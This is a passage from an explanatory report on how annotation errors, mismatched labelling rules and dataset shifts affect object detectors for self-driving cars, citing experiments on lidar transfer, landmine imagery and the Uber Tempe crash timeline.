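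Kognic then checked whether the second group's errors were random. It split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that the training and test labels came from the same workforce. Random errors should have lowered the second group's score, because a detector cannot predict them, but the two groups scored 39.4 and 39.3. Kognic concluded that the errors were mostly systematic and that more labels of the same quality would not remove them.

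Kognic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the test supports only part of it. The second group labelled fewer small objects, which are hard to detect, so its test set was easier and could hide some random errors. Kognic reported one score per detector and did not train a detector on a larger set of the cheaper labels. It did not publish either workforce's costs, so the experiment cannot show which workforce would have produced the better detector for the same money. The final test labels followed the same guidelines as the first set, which favours the detector trained on that set.

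When both groups had labelled the same object, most edges agreed closely, but a minority differed widely, and more often in one direction. These large differences mainly involved partly visible objects, where annotators had to guess the hidden part. Random shifts like those simulated by Bär and colleagues do not reproduce this pattern.

A large set of machine-labelled images is most likely to be better than a smaller, carefully labelled one for common objects in plain view, where label errors are close to random and each new image adds many examples. For vehicles within 40 metres, the Munich machine labels already had an AP of 79.6, and all four detectors improved on that. Careful labels matter more for small, distant or partly hidden objects, where machine labels miss the same kinds of object each time. They also matter more for any class that the labelling model does not recognise, since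 extra images labelled by that model add more unlabelled objects.

Human review of machine labels also has to be careful. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* compared methods of reviewing pedestrian labels and found that the low-quality methods introduced more errors than they removed. The cheapest method, which asked annotators whether a box contained a pedestrian, added several hundred. Methods that measured annotators' agreement more precisely added far fewer. If 70% of annotators would recognise a blurred shape as a pedestrian, a majority vote of three would wrongly reject it 22% of the time, while a vote of 11 would do so 8% of the time.

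## Performance on unfamiliar roads, rare objects and in deployed cars

Most experiments on label errors test a network on images much like its training images. Deployed cars also encounter unfamiliar cities and objects that appear only a few times in the training data. There is much less evidence about the effects of label errors under those conditions, and some of the most useful results come from studies of satellite photographs and landmines.

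### Wrong labels and unfamiliar data

Across many models and datasets, networks that score higher on familiar data usually also score higher on unfamiliar data. Engineers can therefore often choose between networks without testing them in every new place. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label errors can reverse this relationship if the network memorises those errors.

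Their explanation distinguishes signal features, which indicate the class, from nuisance features, which do not. The shape of a car is a signal feature, and the texture of the road beneath it is a nuisance feature. If a labeller marks a car as a truck, the signal features still indicate a car, so a network that reproduces every training label has to use nuisance features to fit the mistake. With more wrong labels, it relies on more nuisance features. On familiar roads, these features vary in all directions and their effects mostly cancel. In a new city, many of them may change together, and their effects can add up.

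For example, suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and answers "car" if the total is above zero. The signal features contribute 1.0 for a typical car, and 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.02. If the nuisance features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, together they typically change the total by only 0.2, so the answer stays right. If a new city shifts every nuisance feature by 0.6 in the direction that counts against "car", the total falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the classifier no longer answers "car".

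Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error for linear classifiers like this one. For a car with a total of s, the chance of a mistake after the shift is at least

1 − exp[−(kτγ − s)² / (2kσ²M²)]

as long as kτγ is larger than s. Here k is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest of their weights, γ is the average shift against those weights, and σ is the spread of the shift in each feature. With the numbers above and a σ of 0.5, the limit is 86%. With 200 nuisance features instead of 100, it is almost 100%. The shift has to work against the weights, however. If the features moved in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel in the new city as well.

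The researchers tested the idea on two sets of images. In one, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the digit's colour gave a hint that was less reliable in the unfamiliar test data. In the other, more than 400 networks identified objects in satellite photographs, where the region of the world gave a similar hint and half of the training labels were wrong. Among networks that reproduced every wrong satellite label, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. When the labels were correct, networks with higher accuracy on familiar images also had higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones, as is usual. This relationship also held, more weakly, for networks that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

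In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of labels randomly wrong, accuracy on familiar data rose as the training set grew, while accuracy on shifted data fell. A set of 3,000 examples has about 600 wrong labels to memorise, compared with about 60 in a set of 300. Testing only on familiar data would therefore give the false impression that the errors had averaged out.

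It is unclear whether driving detectors behave this way. The satellite test used far more wrong labels than a careful audit would find, and the researchers built the misleading hints into the data. The effect also depends on memorisation, and the detector that Wu and colleagues trained with 30% of its boxes missing did not memorise most of the errors.

### Small changes to an image

Memorising label errors can also make a network vulnerable to tiny changes to an image, such as those an attacker might make. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) for data that falls into clusters of similar images, each containing a single class. If every cluster contains at least one mislabelled training image, and the network reproduces all its training labels, then every image in a cluster lies close to one that the network gets wrong.

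A large dataset makes this almost certain. With N equally common clusters and a share η of labels wrong, the number of training images that gives every cluster at least one wrong label with probability 1 − δ is about

(N/η) ln(N/δ)

For 1,000 clusters, 1% wrong labels and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 990,000 images. Accuracy on ordinary test images can still stay high, as in benign overfitting.

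In experiments on handwritten digits, networks that fitted every wrong label became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as the share of wrong labels rose. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make the networks robust, so label noise is only one cause. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly finds, in theory, that overfitted noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even if the true pattern it should learn is robust.

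*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that natural label noise, which comes from human mistakes, damaged robustness less than uniform random noise. This is possibly because people tend to mislabel the same confusing images, which leaves many clusters of clear images without any wrong label. Wei and colleagues, however, found that human mistakes reduced ordinary test accuracy more than random ones.

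These results are for image changes chosen to cause mistakes. Rain or a new camera changes an image much more, but not in the direction that most disrupts the network's output, so the results do not predict how a detector will perform in bad weather.

### Corrected labels at home and away

A landmine dataset offers a more controlled test of how much corrected labels help in a new place. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) relabelled 33,771 photographs of ground, some of which showed replica mines of two types. The training images came from Italy, and separate test sets came from Italy and the United States. The American images differed from the Italian ones in vegetation, slope, camera angle and the appearance of the mines. The original labels for the Italian images matched only 51% of the corrected boxes.

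The researchers trained five sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on each version of the labels. The table shows the average mAP for each set of detectors, scored against the corrected test labels.

| Training labels | Italian test images | American test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.4 | 38.4 | 22.0 |
| Corrected | 87.5 | 42.9 | 44.6 |

Correcting the training labels raised the score by 27.1 points on images from the same source as the training data but by only 4.5 points on American images, so the gap between the two scores doubled. The gain on American images is uncertain. The smallest detector's score on them fell from 36.6 to 30.7, while the medium-sized one's rose from 33.7 to 48.6. The researchers used one fixed random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

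Most of the benefit of correcting the labels appeared on images from the same source as the training data. If memorised errors were the main problem, the corrections should have helped most on the American images. The researchers kept the version of each network that did best on validation images, which may have limited memorisation, and the original errors were not random.

Errors in the test labels had a much larger effect on the American scores. The original American labels had swapped the identification numbers of the two mine types, so the test counted correct detections as mistakes. Detectors trained and tested on the original labels averaged 10.1. Swapping the numbers back raised this to 35.0 without changing any predictions. The other corrections to the test labels raised it to 38.4, and retraining raised it to 42.9. Three quarters of the apparent improvement in generalisation therefore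 came from correcting the swapped numbers.

The choice of detector mattered more than the training labels. In a wider comparison, all the models trained on the corrected labels, but the one that did best on the home data, a small YOLOv12, was not the best elsewhere. RF-DETR-Large, a transformer-based detector, scored 88.0 in Italy and 79.9 in the United States, where it was 37 points above the average for YOLOv8.

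### Datasets that follow different rules

A detector can appear to fail in a new place because the test labels follow different rules from those it was trained on. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna and colleagues, 2024) describes many such differences between driving datasets. Waymo labels a bicycle and its rider as one object and leaves out parked bicycles, while nuImages, a camera dataset related to nuScenes, labels every visible bicycle. Waymo's boxes for construction vehicles include hydraulic arms, but those in nuImages do not. Annotators for nuImages estimated the hidden parts of objects, whereas Waymo's labelled only what they could see. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) adds that nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset, differ on whether a bike lane belongs to the road or the pavement.

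Suppose a street has 100 bicycles, of which 60 are parked. A detector that follows Waymo's rules perfectly finds the 40 moving ones, so its recall is 0.40 when scored against labels for every bicycle. A detector that correctly finds all 100 has a precision of 0.40 against labels that leave out parked bicycles. Both scores are low only because the detectors and the labels follow different rules.

Mixing the datasets in training creates label noise even when no annotator has made an error. If half of the training images come from a dataset that omits parked bicycles, the detector receives opposite labels for the same kind of object. According to the theory of missing labels, it should then score a parked bicycle at about half the proper value, unless it can identify the source dataset from the look of the camera's images.

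Liao and colleagues measured the disagreement by relabelling part of nuScenes under the rules of nuImages. They then scored the original nuScenes labels against the new ones, as if the originals were a detector's predictions, and got an mAP of only 24.4. The score was low mainly because nuScenes derives its camera boxes from 3D boxes, so the labels can be too large or cover hidden objects.

The researchers then trained a network to convert the nuScenes boxes to the style of nuImages by redrawing or removing them. Training on nuImages plus the converted labels gave an average mAP of 39.6 across three detectors, compared with 37.4 with the unmodified labels. Even a severe disagreement between labels lowered mAP by only about 2 points, probably because the detectors also trained on images with the right labels. The quality of the converted labels did not reliably predict the detectors' scores,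 so a developer would have to train a detector to know whether a conversion had helped.

In *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025) converted labels between datasets whose lists of classes also differed. Faster R-CNN's AP was 55.2 when trained on Cityscapes alone and 59.6 when trained on Cityscapes plus two other driving datasets with converted labels. Much of that gain came from having more images. Replacing the converted labels with predictions from a Cityscapes-trained detector gave 56.9, so converting the original labels added 2.7 points.

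### Detectors moved between countries

Differences in box size can cause a much larger drop for detectors that work in 3D. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, 2020) trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on each of five driving datasets and tested it on all of them. On Waymo's American roads, a detector trained on German KITTI data had an AP of 12.3 for cars, against 67.9 for one trained on Waymo. The test required a 3D overlap of at least 0.7.

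The KITTI detector had found most of the cars, but its boxes were the wrong size. When the researchers gave each predicted box the labelled size but kept its position and direction, AP rose from 12.3 to 63.0. The wrong sizes accounted for about nine tenths of the gap. A 3D overlap score is very sensitive to such errors. A box that is centred correctly but 10% too long, wide and high has an IoU of 1/1.1³, or 0.75, and counts as correct. At 15%, the IoU is 0.66 and the car counts as missed.

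Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a truck about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was a car about 4 metres long. Most labelled boxes fitted tightly around the laser points, which supports this explanation. Labelling rules may also contribute. Chen and colleagues found that boxes in Waymo's data included the mirrors. Including mirrors that add 0.4 metres to a car 1.8 metres wide would by itself lower the IoU to 0.82.

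The researchers resized the cars in the training data to match the average size in the new country, then trained the detector a little further on the resized data. This helps whether the size difference comes from the cars or from the labelling rules. The table gives average precision (AP) on KITTI at different distances, with boxes matched by their overlap seen from above.

| Distance | Trained on KITTI | Trained on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, sizes adjusted |
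|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 88.8 | 56.8 | 85.7 |
| 30–50 m | 70.2 | 31.7 | 57.3 |
| 50–70 m | 28.8 | 5.6 | 14.4 |

The size adjustment almost closed the gap for near cars but left about 60% of it for cars beyond 50 metres. Even the KITTI-trained detector did badly beyond 50 metres, where KITTI has few labelled examples. Training on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset helped about as much as the size adjustment. A small number of careful local labels may therefore help more than a large clean-up of labels from elsewhere.

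The same kind of adjustment had almost no effect on results for camera boxes. When Liao and colleagues rescaled the nuScenes boxes to the average size in nuImages, the detectors' average score stayed at 37.4. Camera boxes vary in size with distance and with how much of the object is visible, so no single change of scale can correct them all.

Some of the lost 3D accuracy may matter little to a moving car. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) describes a detector that predicts a vehicle's nearest corner instead of its centre. The paper also measures how accurately detectors place the surfaces closest to the car. Even if a predicted box is half a metre too long, a following car can still stop in the right place when the box's rear face is correct. When the detector was transferred from Waymo to KITTI, there was a trade-off between the quality of the whole box and the accuracy of those near surfaces.

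None of these cross-country experiments varied the number of label errors. They show that changing the country or the labelling rules can lower a score far more than correcting labels usually raises it.

### Rare objects

Random label errors average out only if a class has enough examples. If labellers mislabel 20% of objects at random and the detector in effect takes a majority vote among similar examples, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time with five examples and about 0.04% of the time with 25. A class with many examples may still have only a few of a particular variant, such as an articulated bus seen from behind at night.

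Mislabelled examples of a common class can also outnumber the real examples of a rare one. In a dataset with 100,000 cars and 90 school buses, mislabelling 0.1% of the cars as school buses adds 100 false buses. In ordinary training, these errors hardly affect how well the model recognises a typical car, because 99.9% of similar cars have the right label.

The mislabelling matters if the developer gives rare classes more weight to make up for their small numbers. To give the two classes equal weight in this example, each school bus label must count about 526 times as much as a car label. The cars mislabelled as school buses have a combined weight of about 52,600, compared with 99,900 for the correctly labelled cars, so the network learns to give an ordinary car a 34% probability of being a school bus. *CARE* (2026), a paper on learning from uneven and noisy data, warns that methods for rare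 classes can amplify labelling mistakes in this way because they assume clean labels, and notes that rare classes tend to have more label errors in practice.

Methods that remove label errors can mistake correctly labelled rare objects for errors. Sanyal and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained to resist small image changes failed to fit some mislabelled training images, but also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard correction methods do worse on rare classes and can introduce new errors.

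The clearest per-class result is for driver activities inside the car, not objects on the road. *Exploring Video-Based Driver Activity Recognition under Noisy Labels* (2025) tested a method for picking out correctly labelled videos when half of the labels are wrong. For several activities with fewer than 20 examples, the method selected none of the correctly labelled videos. Giving rare classes more weight during selection fixed much of the problem.

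Direct evidence for rare road objects is scarce, partly because researchers leave them out. Liao and colleagues dropped trains from one of their tests because Cityscapes had too few. Small test sets also make effects hard to detect. If a test has 20 school buses and the detector finds 16, the standard error of its recall is about 9 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points would be too small to detect reliably. With 1,000 buses at the same recall, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

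### Crash investigations

In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives a detailed timeline of how the system classified her as the car approached at about 45 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
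|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's path |

The sensors on Uber's car detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not at a crossing, and it delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After the crash, Uber changed how the system used past positions.

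The report's account of detection and path prediction does not mention training labels. The unstable classification could have come from conflicting labels, since datasets disagree about how to label people and bicycles. It could equally have come from a shortage of similar examples, sparse laser returns or the way the system combined its sensors. The timeline records the system's outputs but not the reasons for them. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

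In 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system. Its recommendations covered driver monitoring, speeding and crash data. US regulators opened an evaluation on 28 January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's page on the crash, the cause is still under investigation.

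The lack of a finding against training labels is weak evidence that they played no part in a crash. To show that labels had caused one, investigators would need to find the relevant training examples, check their labels, retrain the network on corrected labels and run the crash's sensor recording through it. That requires the company's data and computing resources, and several training runs to rule out chance. A company could also state in a recall filing that its software failed to recognise an object, and that an update fixes the problem, without saying whether it corrected labels, added examples or changed the network.

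The number of cases is also small. In ten investigations of serious perception failures, there would be a 60% chance of finding none caused by label errors, even if label errors caused 5% of such failures and investigators could always identify them.
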